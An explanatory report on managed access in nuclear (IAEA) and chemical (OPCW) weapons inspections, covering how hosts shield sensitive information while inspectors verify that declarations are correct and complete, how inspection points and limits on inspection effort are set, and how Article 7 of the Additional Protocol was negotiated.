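# Managed access and the protection of secrets in nuclear and chemical weapons inspections

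## What do inspectors need to see, and what do hosts need to hide?

Managed access is a way of arranging an international weapons inspection so that inspectors can check compliance while the host (the inspected State or, in some cases, the operator of the inspected site) shields agreed kinds of sensitive information. Diplomats wrote the term into two sets of rules in the 1990s, one for chemical weapons and one for nuclear material. Under both, foreign inspectors enter working factories, laboratories and sometimes military bases, where much of what they could see or measure is irrelevant to the commitment they are checking. The host still has to show them enough to convince them that the State is keeping that commitment.

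### Two organisations and their treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that States do not use it to make weapons. It calls these checks "safeguards". Most of them serve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) summarises the treaty's terms. Five treaty members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and count as nuclear-weapon States. They promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards so that everyone else can rely on that promise. They keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, so an inspector cannot treat a uranium plant as evidence of wrongdoing and must check where the uranium goes.

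The IAEA gets its powers from agreements with each State. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the models for these agreements. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on the IAEA document INFCIRC/153, lets the IAEA verify all the nuclear material in a State's peaceful activities. An Additional Protocol, based on INFCIRC/540 of 1997, gives it more information and access to more places. At the end of June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 States with safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. According to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the results for 2024, the agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cover only specified items, and the nuclear-weapon States open only selected facilities,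 under voluntary offers.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which has been in force since 1997 and has no privileged class of members. Every State that joins gives up chemical weapons entirely and must destroy any it has. OPCW inspectors verify the destruction of stockpiles and production plants, and they visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there. Inspecting civilian plants is difficult because the Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so the same chemical can be lawful in one building and a violation in another. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against poison gas, and holds types and quantities that fit that use.

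The OPCW does all this on a modest budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) put it at €83 million a year and reported that a quarter of it was missing in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid.

### Correct and complete

Both systems start from a declaration, in which the State reports what it has. Inspectors check that the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed items exist in the stated form and amount. They also check that it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing that should be listed.

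Checking correctness resembles an audit, in which the inspector goes to the places on a list and counts, weighs and samples. To check completeness, the inspector has to look for things the State has not named, in places it may not have named either. No number of visits can prove that no such things exist elsewhere. The IAEA accepts this in its glossary, where it rules out absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances".

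For its first decades, the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. In the early 1990s, it became clear that some States with comprehensive agreements had nuclear material and activities that they had never reported, Iraq being the best-known case. The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which led to the Additional Protocol. In a State with a comprehensive agreement, its inspectors now look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the State. Undeclared production could involve, for example, an operator putting unreported uranium into a reactor that inspectors visit regularly, irradiating it to produce plutonium, and taking it out again.

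The IAEA's yearly findings reflect the difference between the tasks. In 2024, 137 States had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. In a statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member States that oversees the agency, the European Union (2026) called Additional Protocols "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material. But an Additional Protocol is not sufficient for that assurance, since the 61 States had one and did not receive the broader conclusion.

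Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal for destruction. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the Assad government had left out of its declaration, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors could have checked every declared item without learning that these bombs existed.

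Different tasks call for different kinds of access, and the two organisations have each built a ladder of them.

| Kind of access | Who uses it | Where it reaches | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | IAEA and OPCW | Declared facilities; for the IAEA, only places agreed in advance, called strategic points | Mainly correctness |
| Short-notice visit under an Additional Protocol (complementary access) | IAEA | Any place on a nuclear site, and certain places beyond it | Mainly completeness |
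| Special inspection | IAEA | Further information or locations, in agreement with the State | Cases where the State's information is not adequate |
| Challenge inspection | OPCW, at another member's request | Any place in the inspected State | A suspected violation |

Routine inspections take place at sites that the host has prepared, often over years. Searches for undeclared activity may extend to offices, workshops and military sites, where the host has more to protect and less time to prepare, so these searches put the most secrets at risk.

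### What the inspectors are looking for

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. The IAEA calls uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 low enriched and uranium with 20 per cent or more high enriched. It treats high-enriched uranium as material that a State could use in a nuclear explosive without enriching it further.

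Most enrichment today happens in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders filled with a uranium gas. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, so the gas near the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators link many of them into groups called cascades. The same machines that make fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons if the operator reconnects them or passes the product through again.

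Inspectors use the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. At 5 per cent enrichment, one and a half tonnes of uranium would contain that last amount. The time needed to turn the material into a weapon also matters. The IAEA estimates that a State with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still inside spent reactor fuel.

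Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says that people often mistake the significant quantity for the least material that a bomb requires. If a State can build a device with less, the IAEA could meet its detection goal and still miss the diversion of enough material for a bomb. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium instead of the IAEA's 8. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Moore thinks any change to the figure would be politically charged because the agency is chronically short of money.

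For chemicals, the equivalent tool is a set of three lists, or schedules, in an annex to the OPCW treaty text. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including agents such as sarin, VX and mustard gas and some of their closest ingredients. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that it may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. The schedules identify which chemicals are subject to verification but do not define chemical weapons, so an unlisted toxic chemical can still be one.

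### What hosts want to protect

The Additional Protocol allows managed access to protect proliferation-sensitive, proprietary or commercial information, or for reasons of safety or physical protection. The Convention uses broader terms, covering sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, and adds national security. In practice, the secrets fall into four groups.

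**Commercial processes.** A nuclear fuel maker may have a production step that its competitors would like to copy. Under INFCIRC/153 the State can ask the IAEA to draw a separate accounting boundary around such a step. Inspectors then need to know how much material crosses the boundary in each direction, but not how the step works.

Hosts need to hide know-how that would help others build weapons, and the standard example is the design of a gas centrifuge. Hiding it serves both the host's interests and the treaty's purpose, because the inspectors come from many countries, and one who learned how to build a good centrifuge could take that knowledge home. A promise of confidentiality can be enough to protect a trade secret, but it is a poor safeguard for weapons know-how, because the treaty's purpose requires that inspectors never learn it.

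**Military information unrelated to the treaty.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors, so a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards to fuel a submarine, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. The model agreement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies entitles the IAEA to know the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. But the IAEA consents to the arrangement without receiving any classified information about the military activity. This is a large concession because the fuel may be material that inspectors would otherwise watch closely.

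**Site security.** Knowing where a plutonium store's alarms are and what routine its guards follow would greatly help a thief but not an inspector. The host would have reason to hide this information even if it trusted every inspector.

One object can belong to more than one group. A centrifuge is both a commercial asset and a proliferation risk, and its owner may care more about its commercial value while foreign governments care about proliferation.

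Under the nuclear rules in INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job, and it must take every precaution to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns.

### Why a refusal is ambiguous

If a host refuses to let an inspector into a room, the room may contain a valuable chemical process or a nerve agent, and the inspector cannot tell which from outside. The nuclear rules reflect this ambiguity. Under the Additional Protocol, a host has the right to request managed access, but the IAEA lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the ways a State might conceal a diversion.

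Inspectors learn more from a refusal when honest hosts rarely refuse. Suppose every violator would keep the room shut. If nine in ten honest hosts would too, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and the inspectors learn almost nothing. If only one in ten honest hosts would, the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten. These figures are invented, but they show why a good rule must give honest hosts a way to answer the inspectors' question without opening the room. Once most honest hosts use that substitute, refusing both it and access to the room is stronger evidence of a violation.

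Both sets of rules take this approach. In a challenge inspection under the OPCW treaty text, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means and to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the alleged violation. The Convention also forbids a host from using its right to protect secrets to hide a breach, but that clause alone does not help inspectors who do not yet know whether a breach has occurred.

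Whatever the host shields under the Additional Protocol, the arrangements may not prevent the IAEA from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. At some locations away from nuclear sites, a State that is unable to provide access may satisfy the IAEA through "other means". The Protocol has no such alternative for places on a nuclear site, so there the host may manage access but must still provide it.

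A host that fails to meet these duties can face consequences even if nobody proves a violation. OPCW inspectors must assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, and that report goes to every member State. The IAEA's Board of Governors can act on a finding that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, which is a much lower standard than showing that diversion took place.

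The weak point is the word "reasonable", which neither text gives a test for. Inspectors and hosts have opposite interests, yet they have to work out what it means for each room and piece of equipment. When inspectors say that a host has not offered enough, an honest host may sincerely disagree, and a dishonest one can make the same argument.

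## How are inspection points fixed before inspectors arrive?

Before routine inspections of a nuclear plant begin, the IAEA negotiates with the host State over where inspectors may go, which records they may read and what they may measure. This settles many arguments over what is "reasonable" in advance. The OPCW does the same for the chemical sites that pose the greatest risk. Inspectors then follow a route that both sides agreed in writing, in some cases years before.

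### The public agreement and the papers beneath it

A State's comprehensive safeguards agreement is public and follows the INFCIRC/153 model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The model's terms are written to suit any country, so the agreement is too general to plan a visit from. The State and the IAEA therefore also negotiate "subsidiary arrangements", which specify how the procedures apply in that State. Under the model, they have 90 days to finish, or longer if both agree.

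The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017) is the template for these arrangements. A general part applies to the whole State and covers matters such as who writes to whom, which forms the State fills in and how soon it must report. A separate attachment for each nuclear facility follows. The State and the IAEA can amend any of this by exchanging notes. According to 2016 IAEA guidance for States, the arrangements do not need approval from the Board of Governors, so the Board does not vote on where inspectors go in a particular plant.

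Code 3.1 of the general part sets when a State must tell the IAEA about a new facility. Until 1992, according to the IAEA's glossary, the deadline was 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, so a State could build most of a plant before reporting it. The modified Code 3.1, which the Board approved that year, requires preliminary design information as soon as the State decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first. The IAEA put the change into effect by exchanging letters with States. Iran announced in 2007 that it would go back to the older deadline.

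The first notice can be very short. IAEA guidance gives the example of a letter announcing two light water reactors of about 700 megawatts each. The host then submits a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another, showing the plant as built, at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Early notice can also help the host protect secrets, because designers still have time to put measuring points and cameras away from sensitive equipment.

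The facility attachments are confidential, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to write their requirements into the licences of American plants. The NRC's *§ 75.15 Facility attachments* requires those licences to specify, among other things, the boundaries of the accounting areas, the changes to the plant that the operator must report in advance, the losses of material that require a special report, and what the operator must do at an inspector's request. The NRC also gives operators a reasonable opportunity to help develop the attachment and to comment before the government agrees to it. The United States accepts safeguards voluntarily, so this rule does not bind States with comprehensive agreements. Operators in those States have the same reason to want a say, since they know best which rooms hold secrets.

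### One plant, from questionnaire to strategic points

An imaginary plant makes fuel for power reactors. Each year it presses 100 tonnes of uranium powder, enriched to 4 per cent, into pellets and seals them in metal rods. Its owner has a new way of pressing the pellets and wants to keep it secret.

The owner first fills in the IAEA's design questionnaire, which the State submits. The answers cover the plant's purpose, capacity, location and general layout. They also cover the uranium's form at each stage, its path through the building, and how the operator measures and takes stock of it.

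IAEA staff use the answers to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones for which they can determine how much material enters, how much leaves and how much is inside. They then look for places where the uranium is in a form that they can measure, such as the scales at the powder store. These places, together with the locations for cameras and seals, become the strategic points. INFCIRC/153 defines strategic points as locations that together provide, under normal conditions, the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards, so no single point has to reveal everything. At the State's request, the IAEA may draw a separate balance area around the pressing room and measure at its doors.

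If the plant starts the year with 20 tonnes of uranium, receives 100 and ships out 98, its books should show 22 tonnes. If a physical count finds 21.95 tonnes, 50 kilograms are unaccounted for. At 4 per cent enrichment, that amount contains 2 kilograms of uranium-235, far below the 75 kilograms that the IAEA treats as significant in low-enriched uranium. The gap may be a measurement error, so the IAEA reports such figures with their limits of accuracy. Inspectors can do all this without watching workers make the fuel pellets.

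The calculation works only if the building matches the questionnaire. Inspectors check this through design information verification, which starts during construction and continues until the plant is decommissioned. According to the IAEA guidance, these visits extend beyond the usual inspection points to storage rooms, control rooms and places that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors often make them during the physical stocktaking, when the plant has stopped and they can enter areas closed during operation. They would want to find any door or pipe missing from the drawings, because uranium could pass through it without crossing a measuring point.

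The facility attachment then records the agreed strategic points. Until the two sides have specified these points, the IAEA carries out "ad hoc" inspections, during which inspectors may go to any location where the State's initial report or their own visits indicate that nuclear material is present. Routine inspections allow narrower access, so a host with secrets to protect has a good reason to finish the negotiation.

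### Limits on routine inspectors

Once the arrangements are in force, inspectors on a routine visit have access only to the strategic points and to the plant's accounting and operating records. They can make their own measurements, check the operator's instruments and obtain duplicates of samples. They may not run any equipment or give orders to the staff, so they have to ask for a container to be moved. State officials may accompany the inspectors if they do not delay or impede the inspection.

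The rule that the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs also applies to design information. If the State considers a drawing particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to examine it on the State's premises and leave it there. The State must keep the drawing available for further examination, and the IAEA template allows inspectors to mark it to show they have seen it. Leaving the drawing with the State reduces the risk of a leak from the IAEA's files, but inspectors have to travel whenever they want to check a detail.

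The IAEA must also give hosts notice of routine inspections. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, it must give at least 24 hours' notice, naming the inspectors and the areas they will visit. For most other plants, including the imaginary fuel plant, it must give a week's notice. Design verification visits, which reach furthest into a plant, also require a week's notice, so hosts have more time to prepare for them than for a routine inspection of a plutonium plant.

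The IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. But whenever practicable, it must periodically tell the State the general periods when it plans both announced and unannounced inspections, so the State may know the period of an unannounced inspection but not the date.

INFCIRC/153 also contains an early provision similar to managed access. If a State concludes that unusual circumstances require it to limit access further, the State and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that still allow the agency to do its job. The Director General must report each arrangement to the Board, which is more scrutiny than an ordinary facility attachment receives.

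### How much inspection a plant can receive

The IAEA's older rules did not always cap the amount of inspection. *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968) gave inspectors a right of access "at all times" to any reactor whose inventory, yearly throughput or potential yearly production exceeded 60 effective kilograms.

The effective kilogram is a unit that counts uranium for less when its enrichment is lower. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the IAEA multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. The fuel plant's 100 tonnes of uranium, enriched to 4 per cent, therefore come to 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.04, or 160 effective kilograms.

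INFCIRC/153 set a ceiling on routine inspection for every type of facility, which the IAEA measures in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and a person-year is 300 person-days. In the formulas below, E is the facility's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater.

| Type of facility | Ceiling on routine inspection per year | Example |
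|---|---|---|
| Any facility with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection | |
| Reactor or sealed store | One-sixth of a person-year | 50 person-days |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E person-days, but at least 1.5 person-years | E = 400 gives 600 person-days; E = 100 gives 300, so the minimum of 450 applies |
| All other facilities | One-third of a person-year plus 0.4 × E person-days | The fuel plant, with E = 160, gets 100 + 64 = 164 person-days |

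A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium holds 50 significant quantities, and its ceiling of 600 person-days would allow two inspectors to spend 300 days each there. The minimum ceiling of 450 person-days applies to any plant in this group with less than 225 effective kilograms. Above that level, the ceiling grows only with the square root of the amount of material. A plant with 1,600 kilograms of plutonium has four times as much material but only twice the ceiling, 1,200 person-days, so the inspection time available per kilogram is halved. Large plants may have better instruments and fewer separate storage areas per tonne, but one significant quantity is a smaller share of their material, so its loss is harder to notice.

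These figures are upper limits. The IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and it sets the actual effort based on factors such as the form of the material and the quality of the State's own accounting. A State that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities can ask for consultations. The State and the IAEA can also agree to change a limit if the Board finds the change reasonable.

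### Facility agreements for chemical sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the amount of advance planning depends on the risk. A State must conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW for every declared facility that stores or destroys chemical weapons, once produced them, or makes Schedule 1 chemicals. For most of these, the deadline is 180 days after the State joins the Convention or first declares the facility.

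Schedule 2 plant sites that are subject to inspection also need a facility agreement within 90 days of their initial inspection, unless the State and the OPCW's secretariat agree that it isn't needed. Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants have a facility agreement only if the State asks for one.

The OPCW's member States approve model agreements, and negotiators fill in the details for each site. A facility agreement covers which areas inspectors may visit, which records they may examine, how they take and analyse samples, and how confidential information is handled. For a Schedule 2 site, it also specifies how often and how intensively the OPCW will inspect. The OPCW may leave photographs, plans and other papers in a sealed container at the site for its next visit. Inspectors can then reuse the information without removing it from the site, as IAEA inspectors can with sensitive drawings.

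If there is no facility agreement, the Convention itself governs the visit. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors concentrate on the declared plants and may see things such as ingredient storage areas, pipes, waste-handling equipment and the outside of reaction vessels. If they ask to see other parts of the site, the managed-access rules for challenge inspections apply. At a Schedule 3 site, the inspectors and the host must agree how far inspectors may go beyond the declared plants, and inspectors see records only if both sides agree that this would help.

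The time limits make these negotiations harder. A Schedule 2 inspection can last 96 hours, after at least 48 hours' notice. Inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants require at least 120 hours' notice and normally last no more than 24 hours, so a long argument over one storeroom could use up much of the visit.

The Convention also limits inspections of a State's Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants to a combined total of three a year plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, and never more than 20. A State with 200 such sites can receive at most 13 inspections a year. With 400 sites the formula gives 23, so the limit of 20 applies. Most sites in a large chemical industry will therefore go years without a visit, and writing a detailed agreement for each of them would be hard to justify.

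### What a violator gains from knowing the route

Agreeing on inspection points in advance gives an honest operator time to find ways to answer the inspectors' questions without exposing its secrets. It also helps the inspectors, because a host that blocks an agreed strategic point cannot claim that the request was a surprise.

A dishonest operator learns where routine inspectors will not look. This knowledge is of limited use for stealing declared uranium, because the loss leaves a gap in the books that inspectors can detect if it exceeds the measurement errors. The operator of the imaginary fuel plant would do better to bring in undeclared uranium, process it between inspections and remove it without passing a measuring point. The books would still balance because they would omit both the delivery and the removal. Cameras, design verification or an unannounced visit might expose the scheme,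 but the operator knows where the cameras are and receives a week's notice of design verification.

A State can also avoid the strategic points by building a separate, undeclared plant, as Iraq's programme showed. The Board confirmed in 1992 that the IAEA must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. But comprehensive agreements provide only limited tools for finding undeclared material and activities, according to the IAEA's own guidance.

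Because facility attachments are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the strategic points cover every route through a plant. INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns while applying safeguards, apart from summaries that the Board and the State concerned agree to release. The IAEA template allows the agency to publish approximate totals of nuclear material and a list of facilities with their type, capacity and location. An outsider could use these to roughly estimate the ceiling on inspections at a plant.

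Secrecy keeps this information from competitors and thieves, but the host under inspection already knows it, having helped to write the attachment. Other governments and independent experts cannot see it, so they have to trust the IAEA's judgement that the points are sufficient. The IAEA could reduce this reliance on trust without exposing any plant by publishing how many attachments are in force and how much of its permitted inspection effort it uses in each State, although under the present rules the State would have to agree.

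## How does the IAEA get into places outside the agreed points?

After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly running a large nuclear weapons programme. Part of it was at the Tuwaitha research centre, where *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) describes undeclared nuclear installations almost next door to a research reactor that the IAEA regularly inspected. Iraqi scientists had separated small amounts of plutonium and experimented with three ways of enriching uranium, though none had yet produced material for a weapon. They also planned to seize the high-enriched uranium in an inspected reactor and build a bomb quickly. Before the war, outsiders estimated that Iraq would need at least four or five years to produce enough material for a weapon. David Kay, a senior IAEA inspector, later told the US Senate that it had been 12 to 18 months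 away.

Routine inspectors at Tuwaitha had no right to enter the neighbouring buildings, which contained no strategic points. The IAEA already had the power to request a special inspection when a State's information is inadequate, but it had almost never used it. After Iraq, the Board of Governors confirmed that the power existed, but its rare use had become a problem. As Hirsch explains, a request would imply extraordinary concern, so the IAEA could hardly use one to clear up a minor doubt.

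The drafters of the Additional Protocol wanted a visit that did not amount to an accusation, and called it "complementary access" to suggest an addition to routine inspections. If a State refuses access, the IAEA's Director General can still call for a special inspection, possibly with the Board's approval, according to *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a memorandum for the US Congress.

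### The expanded declaration

Under the Additional Protocol, a State first has to tell the IAEA much more about its nuclear industry. Its initial declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. For each nuclear site, the State supplies a map and describes every building and its use. Under this rule, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings around the Tuwaitha reactor or lie about them.

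The State also reports its uranium mines and some materials that ordinary safeguards do not cover, such as ore concentrate and certain wastes. It lists places that may hold no nuclear material, including laboratories that study enrichment and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Hirsch gives the example of the Kalaye Electric workshop in Iran. In 2003, the government acknowledged that the workshop had been making such parts. The declaration also covers trade in specified nuclear equipment and the State's plans for the next ten years.

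Private manufacturers had the most to lose from these additions, so the drafters kept the questions about their work general. A company that makes centrifuge rotor tubes has to disclose the scale of its operations but not its production method. The State need only make "every reasonable effort" to report the location of private research that involves no nuclear material and no government money or control.

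### From a question to a visit

The Additional Protocol forbids the IAEA to check these declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so complementary access has no fixed timetable. The IAEA may visit a place only on one of three grounds: to seek assurance that it contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, to resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration, or to confirm that a State has decommissioned an old facility. The type of place determines which ground applies and what inspectors may do there.

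| Place | Ground | What inspectors may do | If the State is unable to give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | Absence of undeclared material and activities | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No alternative |
| Declared mines, ore plants and places with material outside ordinary safeguards | Absence of undeclared material and activities | Look around, take environmental samples, use detectors, count and measure nuclear material, read records about it | No alternative |
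| Decommissioned facilities | Confirming their status | Same as on a nuclear site | No alternative |
| Other declared places, such as component workshops | A question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, use detectors, read production and shipping records | Other means |
| Any other place the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and use detectors only if the samples leave the question open | Adjacent places or other means |

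The access in the last row covers the widest range of places but lets IAEA inspectors do the least. A working paper for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, correctly describes the protocol as the basis for access to undeclared locations. At such a location, however, inspectors are at first allowed only to collect samples of soil, air or dust.

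Inspectors can still learn a great deal from samples. They often use swipe sampling, wiping surfaces with cloth to collect particles that show what people handled there. In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA used complementary access at three undeclared places in Iran, which was then applying the protocol without having ratified it. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all three, as the IAEA's Director General told the Board in 2025. They could not tell from the particles how the uranium had got there, and the IAEA spent the following years asking Iran to explain.

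Governments with strong protections for private property wanted the alternatives in the last two rows. Hirsch says the drafters meant them to apply only where access would conflict with a State's fundamental constitutional law, so that a suspect government could not keep inspectors out by passing an ordinary law. For undeclared places, the mention of adjacent locations narrows the exception further, because a State with a legal reason to keep inspectors out of one building would struggle to find one for every street and field around it.

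Before requesting access to resolve a question, the IAEA must normally give the State a chance to explain. It may skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for instance by giving the State time to remove evidence. Even then, it must not draw a conclusion until it has heard from the State.

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and planned activities. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for a routine inspection or to verify its design, two hours' notice is enough to visit any other place on that site, or less in exceptional circumstances. Under these rules, an inspector at Tuwaitha who noticed something odd in a building across the road could have entered it the same morning.

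Several governments resisted these deadlines, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Brazil doubted that 24 hours would be enough, while Syria and Saudi Arabia asked for 48 or even 72. The IAEA's secretariat answered with evidence from field trials, in which inspectors already at a location had asked for very short-notice access to other places on the site. In 34 of 35 cases, they got in within 15 minutes. The hosts had agreed to take part, so the result shows that fast access is practical but not that a reluctant State would grant it. Japan accepted the exception for very short notice on the understanding that it meant cases such as "hot pursuit". The secretariat found that phrase too dramatic and wanted the exception to cover an inspector who simply saw something puzzling. The final text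 lets the IAEA decide what is exceptional.

The two-hour rule depends on another visit, and the host usually has at least a day's notice of that visit, so a careful violator could clear the neighbouring buildings before every routine inspection. But removing every particle is harder than removing equipment, which is one reason sampling matters so much.

The IAEA now chooses where to go partly by working out how each State could acquire material for a weapon, a method described in its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Staff map the possible routes, including those through secret plants, and estimate how long the State would need to complete each one. A route of two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term. Staff give the most attention to short routes and those involving the most sensitive material.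 Complementary access is the main field tool for detecting undeclared steps, and headquarters staff also look for them through work such as analysing information about the State. By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 States. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits of all kinds stayed the same or fell, partly because the work had to fit within the existing budget.

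### Article 7, clause by clause

The secretariat's first draft of the Additional Protocol had no article on managed access, because INFCIRC/153 already allowed some limits on inspectors. States soon objected that the new protocol would take inspectors to many more places. In December 1995, South Africa asked for a right to limit access for reasons of safety or commercial confidentiality, and the next draft included an article on managed access. Almost nobody opposed the idea after that, but Committee 24, which negotiated the protocol in 1996 and 1997, argued about how far managed access should go.

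Under Article 7.a, if a State requests managed access, the IAEA must arrange it with the State. Germany wanted managed access to be mandatory on every visit, but the secretariat thought it wrong to force it on States that did not want it. The final text makes it a right that a State may choose not to use.

The permitted reasons in the same clause are safety, physical protection, commercial secrets and proliferation-sensitive information. The secretariat's draft had covered only safety and commercial secrets. Belgium proposed adding physical protection, and Australia supported it, noting that inspectors rarely need to know how a site in a tense region guards its material. Germany pressed to include proliferation-sensitive information because it had long shared classified centrifuge technology with Britain and the Netherlands and wanted to keep the details from spreading.

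Some States proposed broader grounds for managed access. Germany suggested "classified" information, Mexico suggested "confidential or restricted" information, and Australia suggested national security. The Netherlands objected that a State could classify whatever it liked. The United States, citing its experience of inspections with the former Soviet Union, warned against making everything subject to managed access. Australia later had doubts about "national security", which governments could interpret in many ways, and proposed wording close to the final list. Germany got protection for centrifuge designs and site security, and in return the committee left out the labels that would have let a government restrict access wherever it chose.

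Under the last part of Article 7.a, the host may not use managed access to stop the IAEA from giving credible assurance that there are no undeclared material or activities, or from resolving a question about the declaration. Brazil wanted to delete the first purpose, so that the limit would cover only specific questions and inconsistencies. Germany argued that nobody can prove that something is absent. The secretariat replied that the IAEA did not claim to do so for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a particular location. The United States proposed the word "credible", which sets a standard below proof.

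Greece wanted the text to specify that the IAEA decides which activities are necessary. The committee's chairman considered this redundant because everyone already understood it that way. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the State decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, for example, while the IAEA decides what its inspectors need to do. If the two conflict, the IAEA's judgement prevails under the text. In practice, the State still controls access, and the IAEA can only report a refusal to the Board.

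Under Article 7.b, a State may tell the IAEA in its declaration where managed access might apply. The secretariat had wanted to require this. South Africa called it impractical because no government could keep such a list up to date for every building, and Belgium, Germany and South Korea wanted to drop the provision. The United States and several others defended a softer version, and the committee made the notice optional. Giving notice lets the two sides work out arrangements in advance, but the IAEA also learns where the State keeps its secrets.

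Article 7.c lets a State use managed access before it has agreed any detailed subsidiary arrangements with the IAEA, and no delegation objected to this. But the negotiators never explained how a host and an inspection team should agree on arrangements for a sensitive building when the team has given only two hours' notice, so a host that has not used Article 7.b may have to improvise.

None of these clauses lets a State leave anything out of its declaration. A company may limit what inspectors see in its centrifuge workshop, but the State must still report that the workshop exists.

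### The United States as a worked case

States with large civilian nuclear industries, including Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, resisted a strong protocol partly because it would not bind the United States and so might give American companies an advantage. Hirsch credits President Clinton with breaking the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as its treaty obligations allowed. The resulting American protocol, in force since January 2009, contains all the provisions of the model protocol and adds an exception that the committee had refused to write into Article 7.

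The national security exclusion lets the United States exclude any application of the protocol that would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. A second provision lets the country use managed access to protect the same things. In a 2002 letter to the IAEA, the US ambassador called the exclusion a "unilateral prerogative" and announced that the United States would make full and repeated use of it. The exclusion weakens verification less than it would elsewhere, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. If Iran or Japan had the same clause, it could cover the activities inspectors are looking for.

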